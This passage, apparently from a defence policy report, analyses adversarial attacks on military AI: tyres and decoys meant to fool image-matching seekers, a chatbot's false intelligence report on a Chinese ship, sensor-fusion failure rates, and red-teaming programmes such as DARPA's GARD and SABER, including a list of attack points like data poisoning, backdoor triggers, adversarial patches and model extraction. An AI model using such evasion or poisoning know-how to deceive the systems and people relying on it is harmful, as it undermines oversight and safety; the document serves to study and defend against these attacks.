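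### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine, showed car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Ukraine had also begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, whose seeker reportedly has an infrared camera. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's infrared signature to confuse missiles that compare the seeker's image with a stored picture.

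In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave much the same explanation. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (The Defense Post, *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles*, 2024).

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, which reads too much into it. She offered the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" in a talk about data sets, and in the remarks quoted she cites no Russian order and no missile that missed. Russia has never explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Aussiedlerbote's *The enigma surrounding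 the Russian plane with tire coverings* repeats a NATO official's earlier comment to CNN that they were probably a defence against drones. Both explanations could be true, since a layer of rubber might confuse a seeker and also absorb part of a small explosion.

Whether the tyres attack an AI system depends on the missile. A seeker can match images without a neural network. In a simple version, it slides the stored picture over the camera's picture and calculates at each position

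r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture and the camera's picture, and ā and b̄ are the averages. The value of r is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated pictures. Tyres change many of the bᵢ, so r may fall below the level at which the seeker accepts a match. Defeating this hand-written rule is ordinary camouflage. If the seeker uses a learned detector instead, the same tyres are an evasion attack, even though nobody computed the pattern. They would then count in full towards marginal risk, because people looking at satellite pictures recognised the bombers straight away.

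Nobody has published a measurement of the tyres' effect. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four Tu-22M bombers at Belaya air base near Irkutsk, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. SlashGear says the tyres did not help in this operation because of the way Ukraine carried it out, but they might still confuse missiles. The raid is weak evidence for or against Moore's explanation, because it used drones and the countermeasure is meant for missile seekers.

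Russia has also tried to create false targets. It painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to a real one. At a naval base, it painted the outline of a submarine with a fake sail (the tower on a submarine's hull). The War Zone infers that these were meant to lure imaging seekers, and adds that Ukraine has used physical decoys even more than Russia. Again, there is no count of missiles diverted. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted in August 2024 that simple decoys would work against advanced algorithms. He argued that an inflatable F-35 would fool nobody unless it also imitated a real aircraft's signature and daily routine. The stand-ins at Zhurihe met at least part of that requirement.

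Moore was concerned about how fast the defender adapts. She wanted users in the field to be able to label new pictures and have the model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Six months was her illustration, not a measured delay. RAND allowed much less time for developing a countermeasure, days to weeks, but even that is longer than it takes to move a pile of tyres.

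None of these accounts documents an AI-guided drone being deceived in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders would have trouble confirming such a case, because a video of a drone hitting an inflatable gun looks the same whether a pilot or a model chose the target, and a drone that flies past a disguised vehicle usually leaves no public trace. The best evidence would be the drone's log, which records the detector's output for each frame.

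### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) reports that, during that spring's war with Iran, a false intelligence report claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the claim with a chatbot. The report circulated across the US military, which prepared to intercept the ship.

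Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the operation to seize the ship was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

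All of this comes from anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, and it remains unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

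No account of the episode suggests that anyone deceived the chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model makes up. The case is therefore a malfunction that people failed to catch, and it provides no evidence about the first three links in the chain: an enemy's intent, its access, and the effect of its attack in the field.

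It does provide evidence about the last two, because an error passes through a headquarters the same way whether or not an enemy planted it. The analyst missed this one, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The report's first readers then missed it too. They had less chance of noticing it because the second use of AI had made a model's guess look like a finished assessment, so they could not tell which statements a person had checked. If each machine-generated claim had been labelled, they would have known which ones to examine.

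*The Data Is the Target*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, cites the ship case to argue that enemies will corrupt the data behind decision-support systems. The connection is reasonable up to a point, because the chatbot drew on open sources, to which anyone can contribute, and an enemy could place a forged cargo document there. The case shows that a false conclusion drawn from such material can lead to aircraft being launched, but not that an enemy could produce the conclusion it wanted when it wanted, which is much harder than waiting for a model to make a mistake. If the boarding had gone ahead, China might well have taken the error for a deliberate provocation.

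### Three sensors and a pedestrian

Armed forces hope that a second or third sensor will catch an error in the first. Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined this idea using a civilian accident that involved no deliberate deception. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car being developed by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

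The camera did not detect the pedestrian until two seconds before the impact, although investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board judged the road adequately lit. The software registered an object earlier, but in the last 5.6 seconds it changed the object's label at least six times, and each change erased the record of where the object had been. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

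Erasing the record matters because software needs at least two positions to work out a speed:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The software changed its label for the pedestrian six times in 5.6 seconds, so each label lasted an average of 0.8 seconds. A person walking at an assumed 1.4 metres a second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 1.1 metres in 0.8 seconds. Because the software did not keep the pedestrian's earlier positions when the label changed, it had a series of short, apparently unrelated movements instead of one steady path across the road. When it finally identified the pedestrian correctly, it had too little history to predict a collision. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the crash.

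A military tracker with the same flaw would be easy to attack, because the enemy would only need to make a launcher's label keep changing, not hide the launcher. A pattern that fails to conceal a vehicle might still do this, since the printed patches in RAND's desert trial sometimes made the detector register one Jeep as two objects. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep an internal model of every object in the scene and match new detections to those objects, whatever their current labels. The software would then track a launcher as one object with one path, even if the detector called it a truck, then a building, then a launcher again.

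### The arithmetic of sensor fusion

Sensor fusion means combining the outputs of several sensors or models into one judgement. The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose three sensors each miss a share p of targets. If their misses are independent, the vote misses a target when exactly two sensors miss it or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each of three sensors misses 10 per cent of targets and they fail independently, a majority vote misses 2.8 per cent (2.7 per cent when exactly two sensors fail, plus 0.1 per cent when all three do). If the sensors always fail on the same targets, the vote misses 10 per cent, and the two extra sensors add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between. If the sensors' failures coincide in half of all situations and are independent in the rest, the vote misses 6.4 per cent.

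Zhang and colleagues use the Uber crash as a warning about voting among sensors, because two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. An object that is unusual for one model, such as a person pushing a bicycle, may be unusual for the others too. By RAND's own reading of the investigation, the car acted on individual sensors' detections as they came in and did not fuse them, so the crash did not directly test voting. It does show that sensors can fail together without an enemy causing it. To learn how often this happens, a defender has to record which targets each sensor missed. Two sensors that each miss 10 targets in 100 should both miss about one of them if they fail independently. If they both miss the same eight, the second sensor is a poor backup because it detects only two of the 10 targets the first one missed.

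The figures change again when an enemy tries to fool the sensors. Zhang and colleagues expected that using several kinds of sensor would defeat most adversarial attacks, since a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect radar or a radio receiver. The protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors. The table assumes that each sensor independently misses 10 per cent of real targets and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of decoys that were not made to fool it.

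| The system reports a target when | Real targets missed, no attack | Real targets missed, one sensor blinded | Decoys reported, one sensor fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| At least two detect it | 2.8% | 19% | 9.8% |
| All three detect it | 27.1% | 100% | 0.3% |

Under a majority vote, an enemy that blinds only the camera raises the miss rate from 2.8 to 19 per cent, because both remaining sensors now have to detect the target. That is worse than using one working sensor alone. Reporting whatever any one sensor detects avoids this problem, but it also reports every decoy that fools a single sensor. To choose between these rules, the defender needs to know whether the enemy is more likely to hide its launchers or deploy decoys.

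A decoy that fools two sensors passes the majority vote every time. An enemy would try to achieve this by combining dummy guns with imitated signatures, as Red's commander did at Zhurihe without having to calculate an attack on any model. Defense One lists Chinese companies that sell equipment for this, including camouflage said to hide a vehicle from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras at once, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. These are sales claims, but they make it risky to assume an enemy will deceive only one kind of sensor.

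### Attack, malfunction or ordinary mistake

Sometimes the public cannot tell whether AI was involved. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many critics blamed AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and others who blame the people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls the role of AI unclear. It describes a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion from military to civilian use, and says the site was on an AI-generated target list. Neither article describes an enemy deception, and they could both be right if people left an old error in the data and software passed it on.

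The armed forces themselves may not know how often their AI fails. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A force that does not record where it used AI cannot calculate how often its AI fails, let alone how often an enemy makes it fail. The ship case also lacks a failure rate. One of CNN's sources said such hallucinations had happened before, but one dangerous report in 100 would call for very different measures from one in 100,000.

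Ordinary errors can also hide an attack. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of launchers on a normal day, and an enemy's patterns raise this to 50 per cent. Among 20 launchers, the expected number of misses rises from eight to ten. But chance alone typically moves the count by about two either way, since its standard deviation is

√(20 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 2.2

The defender would need about 100 launchers before the expected difference reached even two standard deviations. It would also need to know how many launchers it had missed, and in war it usually learns this late or never.

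Exercises avoid part of this difficulty because the organisers know where every real and false target is. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, so its instructors could have counted how many decoys fooled the pilots. But armies choose which results to publish, and stories of a clever commander beating a careless one make good training material. Wartime cases have the opposite bias because the public hears only of errors that somebody caught, such as the false report about the ship, which became known after officials had checked it.

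Cases can also change in retelling. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) opens with a US tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire. The crews then shoot at their own side, and six soldiers die. Waltzman and Szayna immediately explain that the story is based on a real event, but that the real tanks had no automated vision. A reader who stopped before the explanation would remember an AI failure that never happened. The real event is better evidence of how badly people can misjudge a battlefield without AI, and assessing AI's marginal risk requires a comparison with such human errors.

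None of these incidents is a publicly confirmed use of a computed adversarial attack in combat. The Russian measures used tyres and paint, Zhurihe was an exercise, and nobody is known to have attacked the chatbot. To confirm such an attack, investigators would have to recover the pattern, obtain the model it was meant to fool, and show that the pattern misleads the model more than a random one of the same size does. Few outsiders could do all this. The victim would rather not reveal the weakness, and the attacker would lose the chance to use the method again by disclosing it, so an army could have tried such an attack without the public hearing of it.

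## Testing and red teaming before and after fielding

Armed forces accept most equipment after testing it under conditions that represent its expected use. The testers know where every real target is, as they would in an exercise. This method assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, but an enemy can choose different ones.

### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose a brigade tests a launcher detector on 300 scenes drawn at random from the terrain and weather in which it expects to fight, and the detector finds the launcher every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

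(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.0099. The brigade can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When no trial fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials would lower it to 0.1 per cent.

The limit holds only for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. Let P(s) be the chance that scene s occurs and f(s) the chance that the detector fails on it. Random testing estimates the average failure rate,

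Σ P(s) f(s)

An enemy that can arrange the scene looks for the s with the highest f(s), which may almost never occur by chance.

Random testing can miss a weakness that a step-by-step search finds, as an invented example shows. Suppose the launcher's crew can set 20 details of its appearance in one of two ways each, such as a hatch open or closed. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, hides the launcher. The chance that 300 random trials include it is 0.03 per cent. But suppose each correct setting lowers the detector's confidence a little. A tester who changes one detail at a time, and keeps every change that lowers the confidence, finds the combination in about 20 trials. The detector passes the random test and fails the search, and both results are correct. An enemy with a good substitute model can run the same search on its own computers.

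Random sampling is not the only ordinary method. Testers often choose a few heights, distances and light levels and estimate the performance in between. This works if performance changes smoothly. If the detection rate is r at two heights d metres apart, and cannot change by more than L per metre, then between those heights it cannot fall below

r − L × d/2

With test heights 50 metres apart and L at 0.1 percentage points, the lowest possible rate is 2.5 points below r. For an aircraft, testers can use physics to choose a reasonable value for L and to identify exceptions, such as speeds close to that of sound. The US Department of Defense (2025) points out in a guidebook for testers of AI-enabled systems that usually no theory predicts where a learned model's performance will change suddenly. Failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. Standard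 test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. Testers may also be unable to repeat a failure, because they cannot reproduce the model's input exactly.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Standard test designs may be enough for the average, but finding the worst case requires a search that uses each result to choose the next trial. Automated search tools need an approved simulation, so their findings have the same weakness as the digital patch tests that failed to predict RAND's desert results. For some models, engineers can instead prove a mathematical limit on the worst error. The proof covers only the changes it specifies, such as all pixel changes up to ε, so it does not cover a net over the launcher.

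A search that finds no failure shows only that one team, with its particular skills and time, did not find one. It does not yield a figure like the 1 per cent above. Many inventors of defences had found no failures in their own work before other researchers broke it.

### An adversarial test, step by step

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. It starts by writing a threat model, which states what the enemy wants the system to get wrong and which parts of it the enemy can reach. Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army lieutenant colonel who manages a red-teaming programme at DARPA, set out eight points of attack in a presentation to prospective contractors (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). An enemy can:

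- stage scenes that end up in the training data
- manipulate the sensors
- corrupt the feed from the sensors to the database
- break into the database and poison it
- tamper with the model itself
- degrade the data that reaches the finished model
- query the model to learn about it or its training data
- place a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch in the scene.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that earlier work had focused too much on the model. For the brigade's detector, the red team might start with staged scenes and patterns on launchers, neither of which requires breaking into a computer system.

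Next, the team decides what the attacker knows. One group of testers could receive the model's weights, as if the enemy had extracted them from a captured drone, while another receives only a sales brochure. The gap between their results shows how much secrecy protects the model. In RAND's image test, the gap was only ten percentage points.

The testers also need a limited budget of money, days and queries, because a team with unlimited resources can usually find some weakness. To estimate marginal risk, the organisers should give a second team the same budget but limit it to nets, decoys, jamming and other methods that do not exploit the AI. Any extra harm done by the first team, which may use any method, is the estimate.

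Both teams then attack the whole system, including its other sensors, tracking software and operators. The result that matters is how many launchers the brigade misses or how many aircraft it loses, and a wrong label on one video frame may affect neither. The organisers need comparison runs without a pattern and with a random pattern of the same size, which RAND did not film on the roof of its Jeep. By the usual statistical standards, they also need about 60 runs with the attack and 60 without to tell a detection rate of 70 per cent from one of 90. Telling 85 from 90 takes nearly 700 of each, more than most outdoor trials can manage.

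A good test records whether the defender noticed the attack, which most laboratory studies don't measure. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of a National Academies (2023) study for the US Air Force, describes a test in which the tester makes a model fail through a simulated backdoor, then checks whether the monitoring software detects the change.

After every update, the red team has to repeat the known attacks and search for new ones. Repeating the known attacks checks that the repair works, but a model retrained on them may have learned only those examples, as RAND's radar detector may have done with its centred reflectors. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses.

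### GARD's tools

DARPA's first large programme on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. Most defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences that would resist broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four resources that the programme's contractors released to other researchers. Armory is a virtual testbed for comparing defences under repeatable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a set of images for studying physical patches that attack object detectors. Google Research contributed a collection of practice defences, which it calls "test dummies", each representing a common approach.

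In March 2024, DARPA gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office defensive technology from its GARD programme, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The GARD page gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how well the technology works. The programme's clearer achievement is that testers no longer have to build every attack from scratch. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers run their defences against known attacks and alter the scenarios. That is useful for routinely repeating old attacks after an update, but a competent enemy will also look for attacks that Armory doesn't include.

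### SABER's plan for an operational red team

GARD's successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a model red team that attacks complete ground vehicles and drones under battlefield conditions. In his March 2025 presentation, Bastian told prospective contractors that no such operational red teaming existed. The Pentagon had no suitable testing ground, tools or tactics for it, and no guidelines for certifying the teams. DARPA's *SABER* page says that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", because researchers have tested attacks mostly under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield's.

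The plan has two nine-month exercises within a two-year programme. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle tries to cross rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions without a human pilot controlling it, and the red team tries to make it fail. The team may combine physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would vary how much information the red team received, and that the team would have to consider effects on several sensors.

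SABER scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. A lower P, T or C gives a higher R. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the targets for the later ones are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it.

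The formula can show progress when the attack does no more damage than before. The figures in this table are invented, and the three weights are equal.

| | First experiment | Fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed under attack ÷ normal speed (P) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Time (T) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Cost (C) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Effectiveness (R) | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The team reaches the 40 per cent goal although the vehicle is no slower. A cheaper and faster attack increases the danger, because an enemy is more likely to use it. But a commander who wants to know how far the vehicle will get needs P by itself.

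Two details in the slides would cause confusion if the final programme kept them. The slides call 1/R a proxy for security risk, although 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging, quicker and cheaper. They also list the mission failure rate as the drone's measure under attack. Dividing the failure rate by the normal success rate would make R fall as attacks improved, so the formula works only with the success rate under attack.

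SABER also excludes conventional jamming and hacking that do not act through the AI. This keeps the work focused, but the results will not show whether an enemy would do better to jam the drone's radio or navigation. SABER's first exercise concerns driving, so it will reveal little about hiding a launcher from a detector.

The contracts are small by defence standards. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from SABER appear to be public, so for now the programme is evidence that the Pentagon recognises the gap and has a plan to measure it.

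### The Pentagon's exercises with language models

SABER deals with models that recognise and classify, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has organised red teaming of language models, with help from the non-profit Humane Intelligence. After a bounty exercise in spring 2024, the office ran a pilot on two possible medical uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts, compared three popular models, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They reported over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", as quoted in Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025).

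That is about four findings per participant. The published summaries do not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. They also group biases, which can harm patients without any enemy, with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Still, the exercise shows that a few hundred users with relevant expertise can produce a long list of problems to investigate. Crowds are less suited to finding attacks that must be computed on a substitute model or that use a document written to mislead one particular intelligence assistant.

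### What the rules require

The most specific American requirement is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational tests, which show whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests, which examine whether it survives attack and how lethal it is. Live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider how the data, model and sensors give an enemy more to attack.

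Several other provisions make such tests more credible. The independent test data must not overlap with the training data, and testers may not share the test data with the developers. The programme manager must give the testers access to training data and technical specifications, and test organisations help write contracts that secure access to the model's weights, which white-box testing requires. The manager must also define what will trigger new tests after the system enters service.

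The manual sets no attack budget, level of attacker knowledge or passing score, so a weak attack could meet its requirements. Its glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis better than the theft of a model. A tester who followed that definition literally might never try to copy the model. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language model inside Maven, although more general test policy may still apply.

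The guidebook quoted earlier, which DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates to 27 February 2025, gives advice on testing during development. It leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a new edition of a separate cyber testing guidebook. In July 2025, slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, listed an online appendix on AI-enabled systems for that edition, due in August. Another guidebook, by the Department of Defense (2025), covers autonomous systems. Programme offices therefore have to gather guidance on adversarial attack from several documents.

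A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's new name, covers the network around the model. It took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems. It requires cyber tests before every decision to authorise a system's use. Teams independent of the developers must do the testing, and they work in rounds of testing, repair and retesting. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the manual also gives more attention to supply chains. Such tests can make it harder for an intruder to alter the training data or steal the weights, but they cannot prevent attacks that need no network access, such as a crew painting its launcher to fool the model.

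Other rules and principles address security more broadly. In 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to adapting its general cyber risk process to AI, and in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 Congress directed it to write a department-wide policy on AI security. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout an AI system's life. NIST's catalogue of attacks is useful for writing a threat model, but NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary.

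### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon adopted an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026). As War on the Rocks describes it, the strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. The list of attacks that live-fire tests must include is in a departmental manual, so the board could probably waive it wherever no law requires the same tests.

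There are serious arguments for moving fast. The strategy's critics in War on the Rocks accept that removing many barriers was long overdue. Security authorisation for a single system can take 12 to 18 months. If a company replaces its model every four months, a model that waits 15 months for approval is almost four generations old when soldiers receive it, and they have to do without the system in the meantime. Frequent replacement can also protect the defender against attacks built for an earlier version.

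The earlier example of a brigade that finds 30 launchers a month with its detector and 10 without it illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there is an even chance that the detector has a weakness that lets the enemy hide five launchers a month, and that a red team needs one month to find and repair it. The table shows how many launchers the brigade can expect to miss because of each policy, depending on how long the detector stays in service.

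| Policy | Three months in service | Twelve months in service |
|---|---|---|
| Field now, never test | 7.5 | 30 |
| Test for a month, then field | 20 | 20 |
| Field now, test during the first month | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On these figures, testing first is better than never testing only if the detector stays in service for more than eight months. Testing while the system is in use is better than either. But the calculation assumes that the red team always succeeds, that the repair costs nothing and that a missed launcher is the worst that can happen. If the weakness could make the brigade fire on a bus, waiting a month may be better even for a model with a short life. The argument for fast fielding is stronger for software that suggests where to look than for software that selects targets, and it holds only if someone tests the software once it is in use.

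Critics doubt that anyone will do this testing. War on the Rocks reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. The unit responsible for AI assurance began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff. In the same period, the number of companies whose leading models are allowed on the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 named assurance as one of its four pillars and ordered standard test methods, but it neither made an office responsible for assurance nor funded it. According to the commentary, the department relies on benchmarks that the vendors supply. A vendor's general benchmark is poor evidence of how a model will respond to instructions that an enemy has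 hidden in captured documents.

The critics add that untested systems may slow adoption, because operators avoid software they do not trust. That is plausible, but a force can also trust a system it has not tested, as the false report about the Chinese ship suggests. Their argument about capacity is stronger, because the board's power to waive a testing requirement does not give it the engineers, computers and data that a test needs.

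Thirty days is also short compared with DARPA's plans for SABER. The first experiment comes after one month and only establishes a baseline, with eight more months of attacks to follow. The comparison is imperfect because a red team can send a language model thousands of prompts overnight but has to drive a vehicle across real ground. A month may be enough to repeat known prompt injections on a new model, but it is unlikely to be enough to design attacks on the whole intelligence system around that model, including its document search, permissions and users.

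One way to reduce the conflict is to involve testers before a system is finished. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including that testers help plan purchases and that tests be repeated as the design develops. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. The recommendations cover weapons in general. For AI, early involvement would let a programme use the contract to obtain the weights and training data, and prepare the test range, leaving less work when a new model arrives.

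### Detecting an attack, patching and retraining

Some attacks will get past any test, so the defender's speed of recovery matters too. Zhang and colleagues at RAND take their model from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a replacement. They adapt this into a cycle for AI in which the defender detects the attack, develops a countermeasure, then updates the software and trains the users.

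The time during which the enemy benefits from an attack is roughly

1 / (k × q) + t_develop + t_deploy

Here k is the number of hidden launchers that drones film each day, q is the share of discarded footage that people check, and the two t values are the days needed to develop a repair and to install it. The first term is the average wait until a spot check finds a hidden launcher.

If drones film ten hidden launchers a day and analysts check 1 per cent of the discarded footage, they will take an average of ten days to find one. If developing a fix then takes seven days and installing it takes one, the enemy has 10 + 7 + 1 = 18 days before the fix is in place. Halving the development time reduces this to 14.5 days. Checking 5 per cent of the footage instead reduces it to 10, but analysts must check five times as much. The true delay will be longer, because one missed launcher does not prove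 an attack, and analysts would have to notice that many of the missed launchers carry a similar pattern.

RAND estimates that a software update takes hours, but this covers only the technical work. If the new version needs a full security authorisation, which takes 12 to 18 months, writing the patch quickly barely shortens the wait. War on the Rocks reports that Congress has written continuous authorisation into law, which should allow updates without a new approval each time. Congress has also provided for the armed services to accept one another's authorisations, but the commentary calls this largely aspirational.

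Training users takes longer than updating software, and RAND allows weeks for it. Some repairs depend on this training, for example when operators have to compare the detector's output with radar until engineers finish a patch. Training also matters when no patch is available. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave some AI systems in service with known weaknesses and to limit the damage by other means.

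Manual 5000.101 directs testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update introduced the weakness, but not if the attack also works on the old model. Switching the detector off may do more harm than the attack. The brigade in the example should keep using its detector while engineers repair it, unless the weakness also makes it report false targets that the brigade would attack.

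## Surveys and experiments on what commanders and operators know

The people using an AI system decide what happens when it errs, however well it did in tests. Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy at West Point, treats their knowledge as a safeguard. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022), an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, he says armed forces should be highly aware of how robust AI systems are before using them in critical missions. He also wants people to work with or supervise the AI because, he argues, they can recognise an attack and guide the system back to appropriate behaviour. He cites no study of people doing this, and he acknowledges that the conditions in which attacks succeed are usually unintuitive for humans, which makes it hard to predict when and where one will occur.

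Senior leaders may lack even a general understanding of the problem. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former official who led digital transformation at the CIA complains that many of them treat AI security like the security of traditional systems. This is one insider's impression, not a survey finding, but the mistake would be serious because network security cannot stop an enemy crew from painting its launcher to fool an AI system.

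"Awareness" can mean knowing that an attack is possible, noticing that one is under way, or knowing what to do next. A briefing can teach an officer that printed patterns may fool a detector. Noticing an attack requires evidence from outside the attacked system, such as a radar track or the operator's own view of the scene. Knowing how to respond requires a procedure the unit has practised.

It is also easier for operators to notice an error than to identify its cause, because errors caused by an attack can look like ordinary ones. An operator can correct a wrong label without knowing what caused it, but the unit needs to know the cause to decide whether to expect more errors of the same kind.

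### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

The largest relevant experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

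Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their response to the AI varied with their score on an index of how much they knew about AI and had used it. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but do not know its limits. If they are right, a short briefing could make an officer who knows nothing about AI more likely to defer to it.

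The curve is weak evidence for that, however, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People who cannot do a task have good reason to accept help. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers on the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

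### The same test at West Point

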